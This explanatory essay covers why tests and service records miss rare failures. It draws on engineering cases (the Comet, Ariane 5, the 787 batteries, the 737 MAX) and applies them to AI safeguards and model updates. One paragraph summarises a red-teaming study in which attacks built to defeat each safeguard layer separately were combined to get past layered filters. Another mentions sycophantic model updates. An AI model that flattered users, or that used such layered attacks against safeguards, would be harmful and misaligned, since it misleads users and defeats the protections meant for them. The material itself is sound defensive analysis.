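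The usual remedy is to make the backups different from one another. Separate teams may design them, or they may use different inputs. An aircraft, for example, can measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Such backups do better than identical ones but, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, still don't fail independently. Engineers with similar training tend to solve the same problem in similar ways and to make the same assumptions about normal conditions. If separate teams all design their engines to withstand a four-pound bird, a twenty-pound swan would probably damage any of them.

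AI developers also rely on layers of protection. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and sometimes have another model monitor it. Suppose the model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000 and a filter also misses one in 1,000. If these failures are independent, one dangerous request in a million gets past both. But if one in twenty of the requests the model wrongly answers also gets past the filter, one in 20,000 gets through, fifty times as many. A third layer that missed the same requests would not reduce that number.

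There is good evidence that AI models share such blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got the answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. These were mistakes on test questions rather than failures to stop an attack, so they do not directly show how often safeguards would fail together. But they make it a poor starting assumption that a model will fail independently of the model it monitors.

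Attackers can also trigger a combination of faults deliberately. McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built safeguards with one filter before a model and another after it. These safeguards blocked every attempt by a standard attack method on a set of highly dangerous requests. The researchers then worked out how to defeat each layer separately and combined those methods in one message, and 71 percent of the attacks succeeded. The million-session wait for a given triple applies to accidents, and an attacker who can study the layers one at a time may need only a tiny fraction of that many sessions.

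### How many factors software failures need

Failures that need three or four conditions are hard to find, but they may be a small share of all failures. In 1999, researchers at NIST began using reports of software failures to work out how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one. If a microwave oven failed only when someone set the power to high and the time to 20 minutes, that would count as a two-factor failure.

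In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a large scientific data system that NASA was developing and compared them with earlier counts. NIST later added data on network security software and on an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which researchers had planted the faults. The figures below are cumulative percentages of failures.

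| Software | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Most factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 4 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 4 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 6 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 6 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 5 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 5 |

In every system studied, one or two factors were enough to cause more than half of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. Kuhn reports in *Our Research Program* that the limit of six has since held always or nearly always, across thousands of failure reports. Simple failures can also be serious. Kuhn and colleagues mention the USS Yorktown, a US Navy ship whose network crashed because one database field contained a zero.

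This is the best evidence against the view that accidents come from too many possible combinations to test. Testers can switch on a condition in half of their tests, even if it occurs in only 1 percent of sessions. Each test then covers many combinations at once. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 possible arrangements, but 13 well-chosen tests include every arrangement of every three settings. For the shop's forty conditions, about 220 well-chosen tests would include every set of four. In ordinary use, one particular set of four would take 100 million sessions on average to appear.

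The counts probably understate how complex the remaining failures are. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), whose *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* supplied the browser and server figures, acknowledge that people may simply have found the easier bugs. A failure that needs eight conditions and hasn't happened yet won't be in any database. The medical figures come from only 109 of 342 recalls, because the other reports didn't give enough detail. Some of the server counts may instead be too high, because some reports listed every setting on the machine when perhaps only one or two mattered.

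If simple failures disappear first, the failures that remain in software that has been in use for longer should be more complex. Kuhn and colleagues expected this pattern but didn't find it. The medical devices were already on the market, yet their failures were simpler than those of software still in development. The network security products were also on the market, but only 17 percent of their failures needed just one factor, the lowest share in the table. NIST thinks that testing and use may gradually remove the simpler failures and leave those that need more factors. In a later study, *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff found signs that hard-to-reproduce bugs involve more factors on average.

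The short test lists have limits. Somebody has to know the right result for every test and to have thought of each condition beforehand, because tests drawn from the shop's forty conditions can't cover one that isn't among them. The lists also don't cover the order in which things happen, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. Forty events allow 9,880 sets of three but 59,280 ordered sequences of three. Order mattered at Three Mile Island, and it will often matter for an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps.

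### Whether the pattern holds for AI models

Conventional software fails in simple ways partly because programmers write it as a series of explicit choices, such as "if the pressure is below 10". In the flight software of two aircraft models, 94 percent of these choices depended on one or two variables, according to figures in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*. A neural network makes few such choices. It runs one long calculation in which almost any part of the input can affect the answer. Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak told a workshop at the US nuclear regulator that testers therefore have to judge their tests of a neural network by which combinations and sequences of inputs they have covered, not by how much of its code they have run. Their slides listed empirical studies as still to come.

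In *M³-Test* (November 2026), Wan and Wang gave four small models 1,500 questions about pictures. They altered the pictures in five ways, such as blurring them, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This produced 40 single changes and 400 pairs of one picture change and one wording change. In one example, a model correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question had a few wrong characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were present.

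The two most accurate models, both from the Qwen family, failed under at least one combination of changes on 26 to 29 percent of the questions they had answered correctly under all 40 single changes. Yet fewer than 0.6 percent of their individual answers to those questions were wrong. An average accuracy figure would have hidden the problem, because the failures clustered. Questions that failed under two or more combinations were about five times as common as they would have been if failures were independent. About 90 percent of the failures happened again when Wan and Wang repeated the tests, so they were not random.

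It took only two small changes to produce these failures, which fits the NIST pattern. But using a small set of tests to find them worked less well. Wan and Wang described each combination by four settings (the type and strength of both the picture change and the wording change) and built lists of 25 tests that included every pair of settings. For the Qwen models, these lists found on average only 53 to 57 percent of the vulnerable questions. Testing the strongest distortions first found 65 to 68 percent. It still missed many because a model could answer a question correctly with the heaviest blur and get it wrong with a lighter one.

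People who test combinations in ordinary software divide a range of values into a few groups and try one value from each, assuming that a program that works at a pressure of 5 will also work at 6. That assumption may not hold for a neural network. A failure may involve only two factors and still be hard to find, because it occurs at particular values of those factors.

Starting with the combinations that had most often made the other three models fail worked better. This found about 80 percent of the vulnerable questions in 25 tests, nearly as many as a list based on the model's own past failures. The result is useful to a company replacing one model with another, but it also suggests that such models are less useful as independent checks on each other, because the same kinds of distortion tend to make both fail. All four models are small and far behind the current best, so the percentages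 may not hold for stronger ones.

Average performance is easier to predict. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested five small AI systems that sort images or text, using one or two distortions at a time, and predicted how accurate the systems would be under three or four. If distortions act independently, their effects multiply, so a system that is right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time under three separate distortions should be right 50.4 percent of the time under all three together. Distortions often interact, so they trained a second, simpler model on the results to learn how. Its overall predictions were within 7 percent of the measured accuracy. That is accurate enough for choosing a camera or a model, but much too coarse for predicting a failure that happens once in a million uses, and the predictions don't identify which inputs will fail.

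Failures on the road can involve more than two factors. Kuhn (2024) describes a car that did not brake for a truck's trailer and counts four factors, all of them ordinary: the side of the trailer was white, the sky behind it was bright, the trailer rode high off the ground, and it stood across the road. Testers have also begun to apply combination testing to large language models, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). But the factors are hard to identify when the input can be any text, and harder still when an agent's earlier actions become part of the input.

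### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM used service records from nine large IBM products to estimate how long one machine would have to run, on average, before each fault caused a problem. In one typical product, 34 percent of the faults would each cause a problem about once in 5,000 years, the figure mentioned earlier, and another 29 percent about once in 1,600 years. Fewer than 2 percent would do so as often as once in five years.

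Those few frequent faults caused about two-thirds of all failures, while the rarest 63 percent of faults caused only 2 or 3 percent. Adams concluded that customers should not rush to install every fix, because most fixes removed a fault the customer would never have encountered and any fix could introduce a new one. One obvious explanation for the rarity of the 5,000-year faults is that each needed a combination of conditions, but the study doesn't prove this, because Adams measured how often faults caused problems, not how many conditions they needed.

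Suppose a product has 1,000 faults distributed in this way and nobody fixes any of them. After 100 machine-years, users will have experienced about 1,000 failures, and nine out of ten new failures will come from a fault they have already seen, but they will have seen fewer than 200 of the faults. After 1,000 machine-years, only about one failure in fifty will come from an unfamiliar fault, but nearly half of the faults will still be unseen. Engineers who judge by the failures that reach them could easily think they know the system much better than they do.

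They can estimate the share of unfamiliar failures without knowing how many faults exist. The method comes from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Sort the failure reports into kinds and count the kinds that have appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ all failures seen

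If the shop has 200 failure reports, and 30 of them are each the only one of its kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15 percent.

This works because, if the reports arrived in no particular order, the last one is no different from one drawn at random. Of the 200 reports, 30 are each the only one of their kind, so the last report had about a 15 percent chance of being new when it arrived. The next report should have nearly the same chance. With 200 reports, the estimate is fairly rough. If another 20 kinds had appeared exactly twice, a 95 percent interval would run from about 7 to 23 percent.

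The estimate depends on how the shop sorts its reports. If it groups every wrong delivery date as one kind of failure, it will have fewer one-off reports and a lower estimate than if it separates them by cause. A hundred complaints about the same breakdown should count as one report, because counting them separately enlarges the total and makes new kinds of failure look less likely. The estimate also assumes that the next failure comes from the same system in the same conditions, so it is of little use once the shop replaces the model or lets it issue refunds. Researchers who forecast rare behaviour in AI models from a limited number of tests must make a similar assumption.

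The estimate does not measure how much harm a new kind of failure would do. The shop would get the same 15 percent whether its 30 one-off reports were about clumsy greetings or customers who had received someone else's home address.

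## What service revealed in earlier technologies

Companies test airliners and rockets for years before anyone depends on them, but a few of these machines have still failed in service in ways nobody expected. Investigators recorded what the engineers had tested, what they concluded from the tests, and how much use it took to prove them wrong.

### Repeated use

The de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. The pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air was about 50 percent greater than usual, and the cabin swelled slightly on every climb and shrank back on every descent. Enough of these cycles can cause fatigue, in which metal cracks under a load it once carried easily.

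De Havilland knew it was going beyond earlier experience. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), British rules required a test to one and a third times the working pressure, but the company tested two large sections of cabin to twice the working pressure. Its engineers believed that a cabin undamaged by this test would not fail from fatigue in service, and the British airworthiness board agreed. When experts began to worry about cabin fatigue in 1952 and 1953, de Havilland pressurised the front test section another 16,000 times. It cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles in all. The company wanted the Comet to last 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800.

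On 10 January 1954, a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services while a committee looked for possible causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause, but it also had steel plate fitted around the engines in case a turbine blade broke, although no blade in that type of engine ever had. The chairman of the airworthiness board wrote that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The modifications did not address cabin fatigue, because a test of 18,000 pressure cycles seemed to have ruled it out. Flights resumed on 23 March, and sixteen days later a second Comet broke up near Naples after only 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people. The whole fleet had flown just under 25,000 hours.

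A government laboratory then put a complete Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurized the cabin to simulate flights. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and its cabin burst after another 1,830 simulated ones. The total of 3,060 was about a sixth of what the test section had withstood.

The strength test had probably made the test section more resistant to fatigue. At normal pressure, the stress at the edge of a window corner was over 40,000 pounds per square inch. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over the surrounding two or three inches. Doubling the pressure should have raised the corner stress above 80,000, well past the 65,000 at which the alloy breaks. The metal there stretched instead of breaking, by too little for anyone to see, and stayed stretched when the pressure came off. The metal around it sprang back and squeezed it, so normal pressure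 then put much less stress on that corner than on the same corner of a new cabin.

No Comet in service had been through this treatment, and the Comet tested in the tank had never been pressurized beyond one and a third times its working pressure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the long test life largely to this effect, while the British court called it a partial explanation. The test section was also an incomplete cabin, closed off by a stiff bulkhead near the windows. Fatigue lives also vary by a factor of nine or more between structures built to the same drawings.

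De Havilland's chief structural engineer had known that the earlier overpressure might lengthen the section's life, but he thought 18,000 cycles left so much margin that it didn't matter. The court considered this reasonable given what people knew then. In 1956, British rules began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. The redesigned Comet 4 entered service in 1958, and the type flew 1.7 million hours in all, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*.

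Fatigue surprised the industry again thirty years later. Boeing had pressurised half of a 737's fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's intended life, and found no major cracks. Metal strips called tear straps divided the skin into ten-inch squares. A crack was meant to turn at a strap and open a small flap that would let the air out safely. Boeing tested this design by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section. But on 28 April 1988, an 18-foot length of cabin roof tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and the pilots landed with the other 94 people.

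The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, far fewer than the test had simulated. But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory, while the aircraft was 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air. Boeing had found it hard to apply the glue that joined the skin panels of early 737s. Where the glue failed, moisture corroded the joint and the rivets had to carry the load. Small cracks then grew at many neighbouring rivet holes and suddenly joined into one too long for the tear straps to stop.

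*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses Aloha 243 to define an epistemic accident, which happens because a technical belief proves wrong even though engineers had good reasons to hold it. It differs from Perrow's normal accident, in which ordinary faults happen to coincide. The sequence at Three Mile Island would probably never happen again in the same form, and engineers learned little about valves from it. Epistemic accidents are more likely in innovative designs than in merely complex ones. Because every other aircraft of the same design depends on the same mistaken belief, these accidents are likely to recur, and engineers can learn a lot from them.

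The two Comets fit this description very well, but Aloha 243 less so. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* traces reports of corrosion in these joints back to 1970. Boeing stopped building the joint that way in 1972, and in 1974 it told airlines to inspect existing joints for fatigue cracks. By 1987 cracks had appeared on aircraft in service, including at the right-hand counterpart of the left-hand joint that later failed. The FAA then required inspections of only two joints, and neither of these was among them. One passenger noticed a crack in the skin while boarding Flight 243 but didn't mention it to the crew.

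The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gave the airline's failure to detect the damage as the probable cause. Downer answers that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that warnings like these stand out only afterwards. He is right about the tear straps. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a paper in NASA's archive, also notes that Boeing's design had not originally allowed for many small cracks joining up. But an inspector didn't need to know that to find the cracks.

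Mistaken trust in the second safeguard made thorough inspection, the first safeguard, less likely. Planners expected any rupture to be small and obvious, so they left the thin fuselage skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft. After the accident, the FAA made corrosion programmes compulsory. It also required manufacturers of new designs to show, with full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread cracking would not occur within an aircraft's intended life.

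### Changed conditions

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. The fault was in software that had worked on every flight of the previous rocket, Ariane 4, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The software ran in a unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. One part of it aligned the unit before launch and was useless after liftoff. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly if they halted it in its last seconds. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

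This part of the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number grew too large for the format. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but protected only four to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they reasoned that each was physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of this variable on Ariane 4.

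The error alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The designers had assumed that any error would come from a random hardware fault, so they programmed the computer to shut down and hand over to an identical backup. This design could survive any single breakdown, but not a common-cause failure. The backup ran the same software and had failed a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

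The engineers had tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never with Ariane 5's flight path, which they had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. A ground test with that path would have exposed the fault. The engineers also ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with a software model in place of the real unit. They had originally planned to include the real unit but dropped it in 1992, partly because it had already passed its own tests and partly because the simulator couldn't produce precise enough signals. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it better to lose some precision than to leave the unit out.

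The board recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off and testing the complete system with as much real equipment as possible. It also recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate after an error, according to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*. The board rejected the view that software is correct until someone shows it to be faulty. The Ariane 4 record had been good evidence only for rockets that flew the way Ariane 4 did.

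### Predicted rates and the actual record

The Boeing 787 had large lithium-ion batteries, which were so new to airliners that the FAA wrote nine special requirements for them. The main danger was that a cell would overheat uncontrollably and release smoke or flammable liquid. In Boeing's tests, nothing caught fire and overheating did not spread from one cell to the next, according to AIN's *U.S. Authorities Find 787's Certification Assumptions Unsound* (2013). Boeing estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours.

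On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing. The entire fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

At the predicted rate, 52,000 hours should have produced 0.0052 events, and the chance of two or more was about 0.0052² ÷ 2, or one in 74,000. The actual rate was one event per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events give only a rough estimate, but even the low end of the 95 percent interval is about 46 times the prediction. If there had been no events, the same record would have shown only that the rate was below about one in 17,000 hours, so a short record can disprove a claim of extreme reliability but cannot confirm one.

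Boeing estimated how often the battery would overheat from the failure records of similar batteries, a method the Japan Transport Safety Board judged probably inappropriate. The board counted three overheating events in less than 250,000 flight hours, a rate at least 120 times what Boeing had predicted. The NTSB found that the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had tested a version that differed from the final design and had not tested it under the most severe conditions possible in service. Boeing's analysis also hadn't considered that a short circuit inside one cell could make the others overheat. At the factory, investigators saw that welding produced debris that could cause such a short circuit, and that inspections could not reliably find the debris.

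FlightGlobal reported that the investigators blamed both Boeing's design requirements and the FAA's failure to notice what was missing from them. The FAA grounded the American 787s until Boeing had modified the batteries. Boeing also enclosed each battery in a steel box with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The box and duct would protect the passengers even if the estimate of how often cells fail was wrong again.

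Some NASA managers underestimated the risk of the Space Shuttle by even more. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that they put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers thought it was closer to one in 100. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used three decades of operating experience to recalculate the risk of the early flights and arrived at roughly one in ten.

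Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. If the risk had been one in ten on each flight, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would have been 0.9²⁴, or 8 percent, which is too high to rule out that level of risk by the usual 5 percent standard. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights would have been about one in 4,000.

The NASA analysts also concluded that the risk hardly fell over those first 25 flights. It later fell in steps to about one in 90, mostly after the losses of Challenger and Columbia. Flight experience alone had not made the shuttle much safer, because nobody corrected the main sources of danger until after the accidents.

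### Delay and scale

A drug can harm many people without anyone noticing if it causes a condition that is already common. In 1999, the American drug company Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, which was intended to relieve arthritis with less risk of stomach bleeding than older painkillers. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then it had been on the market for more than five years, and some 80 million people had taken it.

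About 5,000 people had taken part in the main arthritis trials of rofecoxib before its approval, most of them for months rather than years. In the later trial that led to its withdrawal, people on rofecoxib had 1.50 serious heart or circulation events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for people on a placebo. At those rates, an early three-month trial with 1,000 people on each treatment would have produced, on average, about four events with the drug and two with the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

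At the same rates, a million people taking the drug for a year would have about 7,200 events in addition to the 7,800 expected without it. A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller. If the drug had instead caused a rare and distinctive illness, a few dozen cases might have been enough to raise concern.

An early sign came from a trial of about 8,000 people, published in 2000, in which heart attacks were several times as common with rofecoxib as with an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, which was possible, and the trial had no placebo group that could settle the question. The decisive trial had a placebo group because it was testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. It followed about 2,600 people for up to three years, and in the original analysis the two groups began to differ in cardiovascular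 risk only after about 18 months.

Scientists led by David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration later estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007, Congress gave the agency the power to require safety studies after approval, and told it to build a system for monitoring drugs through medical records. Rofecoxib was very widely used, but much of the harm was invisible until somebody compared its users with similar people who weren't taking it.

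### How typical these cases are

These technologies show that tests and widespread use can miss serious faults, but not how often this happens, because all of them are famous for having failed. The faults may also have been foreseeable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a misconception to see disasters such as Three Mile Island and Challenger as freak accidents, because people knew the hazards beforehand but didn't act, for organisational, political and economic reasons.

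The inquiries partly support Kroll and colleagues. Ariane's engineers had singled out the variable that overflowed, de Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the overpressure might make the test section's results misleadingly good, and the FAA knew enough about lithium-ion batteries to write special rules for them. But in these three cases, people knew about the general hazard and had a seemingly good argument, which turned out to be wrong, that it wouldn't cause an accident. Calling such a hazard "well-known" makes the engineers' task look easier than it was. Aloha 243 supports Kroll and colleagues most strongly, since people had already found cracks in the same kind of joint.

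In hindsight, people also forget the warnings that came to nothing. After Elba, the committee worried about fire, turbine blades, the flying controls, gusts and the wings, and none of these had caused the crash. At the inquiry, an expert on adhesives blamed the glue that held the Comet's skin to its frame. Gluing them was fairly new, and in the wreckage the skin had come away from the frame in many places. But de Havilland had used the same glue on other aircraft for years without trouble, and the court rejected the theory. If the glue had been at fault, the decision to rely on it would now look reckless. On Ariane 5, three variables were unprotected and only one overflowed. The inquiry board noted that in a programme of that size, reviewers successfully deal with thousands of potential failures.

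Knowing the cause of one accident can change how people see another. Eight months before the Elba crash, a Comet broke up in a violent thunderstorm near Calcutta. An Indian court attributed the crash to the storm or to the pilot's handling of the aircraft in it, and the British court found no sufficient reason to doubt that. The FAA describes the crash as the first in a series of three, and in hindsight it is easy to see it as an early warning of fatigue.

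A fairer test includes the successes as well as the failures. Europe has built six numbered models of Ariane. Two, Ariane 2 and Ariane 5, were lost on their first flights. Ariane 6 put satellites into orbit on its first flight in 2024 but could not complete the final firing of its upper stage. Two losses in six first flights is a high rate, but six flights are too few to estimate it precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 78 percent.

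Ariane 5 flew 117 times between 1996 and 2023, and five of those flights failed completely or partly. Four of the five were among the first 14 flights, and only one was among the next 103. The fourteenth flight, which failed, was the first of a more powerful version with a new main engine. Ariane 5 was clearly much more likely to fail when it was new, and a major change brought back some of that risk.

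SpaceX's small Falcon 1 failed on its first three launches. The much larger Falcon 9 reached orbit on its first attempt and didn't lose a whole mission until its nineteenth launch. SpaceX had learned from the Falcon 1, but the Falcon 9's early successes didn't guarantee that its serious faults were gone.

New airliners are much more reliable than new rockets. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995, and for more than twelve years no airline lost one in an accident. Then, in January 2008, both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power on the approach to Heathrow, and it landed short of the runway, though everyone survived. Investigators concluded that ice had probably built up inside the fuel pipes during the long, cold flight from Beijing, then come loose and blocked the flow to both engines when they needed more fuel. Cold flights, a little water in the fuel and sudden demands for power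 were all routine, but 777s had flown millions of hours before these conditions combined in this way.

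## Why experience with one version carries over imperfectly to the next

Many modern airliners have long safe records like the 777's. Airlines worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over a recent five-year period, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators. No test can establish such reliability in advance, yet most new airliners achieve it. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), Downer tries to explain how.

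### How airliners became so reliable

Officially, regulators certify a new airliner by testing its parts and calculating how much reliability its backups add. Downer argues that this method cannot justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours, because a test never matches real use in every respect that matters and backups can share a cause of failure. Most engineers can tolerate small discrepancies of this kind, but even small ones undermine a claim about a billion hours.

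The claims have nonetheless mostly proved right. Manufacturers sell thousands of nearly identical aircraft, many of which fly 20 hours a day, so after some years anyone can check the claims against the record. Downer's explanation is that regulators don't really depend on the tests. They look at how earlier airliners have performed, check that the changes won't make the new one worse, and assume it will be about as reliable. An army similarly estimates the reliability of its rifles from how often they have failed.

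This approach needs a long service record, a stable design and the steady correction of faults found in service, which Downer calls recursive practice. None of these is much use alone. If manufacturers changed the design radically every few years, the long record would describe aircraft they no longer built. Even with a stable design, nobody would find the faults that appear only in rare circumstances if manufacturers sold just a handful of aircraft.

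Correcting faults also depends on a stable design, because the lessons are often very specific. From Aloha 243, engineers learned how metal fatigues around a certain arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air. That knowledge applies almost exclusively to aircraft with similar joints. Corrections lower the failure rate, but regulators can predict a stable design's reliability without them. A design that fails once in 10,000 flights will go on failing at about that rate if nobody improves it.

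Keeping aircraft designs stable means delaying or forgoing improvements. Aircraft that merge the wings and body into one shape might be quieter and use less fuel, but airlines still fly planes with a tube-shaped body and separate wings. Manufacturers waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners, even though both save weight and therefore fuel. Downer thinks manufacturers accept such delays because a reputation for crashes would ruin them.

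The military examples are a weak point in the argument. Downer also writes that military aircraft are orders of magnitude less reliable than airliners, so their record can't have shown that the new technology was safe enough for passengers. Very little experience with metal carries over to composites either, according to *Composite Structures, Design, Safety and Innovation*. Downer acknowledges a study in which many aviation engineers described the switch to composites as radical. If they are right, the industry has managed at least one radical change without a long record to rely on, and tests and analysis must deserve more credit than Downer gives them.

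### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976, shows how abandoning the usual design can leave engineers with little operating experience to draw on. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, which required a different wing, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000.

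Before its fatal crash, Concorde had never had one, but even 50,000 flights without a fatal crash would have shown only that the rate was below about one in 17,000 flights. The crash was less surprising than the long clean record made it seem. At the recent worldwide rate for airliners, the chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 flights would be about 2 percent, and the fair figure is somewhat higher because airliners of Concorde's time crashed more often.

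Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it. One crash is too little evidence to settle this, because the 95 percent interval for its crash rate runs from one in about 9,000 flights to one in 2 million, and the safer end is not far from the rate for ordinary airliners. The uncertainty supports Downer's broader point, since 27 years of flights weren't enough to show how safe Concorde was.

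Nuclear reactors have the same problem. If all of the roughly 400 reactors operating in 2011 had run for 60 years without an accident, the zero-failure bound would still be one accident per 8,000 reactor-years, and Downer notes that regulators require a rate about ten times lower. Downer cites estimates that put the actual record at one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, which is worse than that bound.

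Reactors also differ far more than airliners do. Some use ordinary water as a coolant, others gas or molten salt, and each type has gone through several generations. Builders then adapt each plant to the earthquake and flood risks of its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly said that those designs were irrelevant to the safety of other plants. Downer points out that, by the same reasoning, years without an accident in one design are not evidence that another is safe.

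Downer, in *Rational Accidents*, a later book, extends these doubts to deep-sea drilling platforms and the systems that control nuclear weapons.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, although the 737 should have been an ideal case for relying on past experience. The crashes killed 346 people in total, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. Regulators first certified the 737 in 1967, and airlines had been flying it for about half a century by the time the MAX, its fourth generation, won approval in March 2017.

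The 737 MAX had new engines of a different size and in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where it was fairly mild. It later adapted the software to keep the nose from rising too far at low speeds, and made it much more aggressive. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a bad reading could make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong. According to AVweb, nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification.

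Regulators allow a manufacturer to certify a modified aircraft without reassessing the parts that the changes don't affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. It found that the rule worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effect, how systems worked together or how pilots would respond. The panel recommended that regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew and maintenance staff.

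Years of flying earlier 737s remained good evidence about the many parts of the MAX that Boeing had left unchanged, but poor evidence about how pilots would cope when software kept pushing the nose down while several alarms sounded, because earlier 737s didn't have that software. The panel also asked the FAA to re-examine its assumptions about how quickly pilots recognise and respond to a failure. Those assumptions had worked well for decades in aircraft with simpler systems.

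Boeing and the FAA could list the differences between the 737 MAX and its predecessor, and an engineer could trace which parts each difference affected. Boeing and the FAA still missed how the changes would interact. AI developers who retrain a model can't make an equivalent list, because training may alter any of the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

### What can change between AI versions

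AI companies have two of Downer's three ingredients to some degree. They have an enormous volume of use and can correct some faults within days, but they lack the third ingredient, stability. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch the previous May. That is about one every ten weeks, all under the same name. Developers who build on a dated version can avoid such updates for a while, but people using ChatGPT generally can't.

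An update weakens some of the earlier evidence more than the rest, depending on what the company changes.

| What changes | Earlier evidence that the change weakens |
|---|---|
| Training data | Error rates on particular subjects, and lists of questions the model gets wrong |
| Training method | How honest or flattering the model is, and what it refuses to do |
| Tools | How much harm a typical mistake causes |
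| Memory | Results from conversations in which the model knew nothing about the user |
| Standing instructions | The model's usual tone, and how it handles requests near the limits of what it may do |
| Safeguards | How often dangerous requests succeed |

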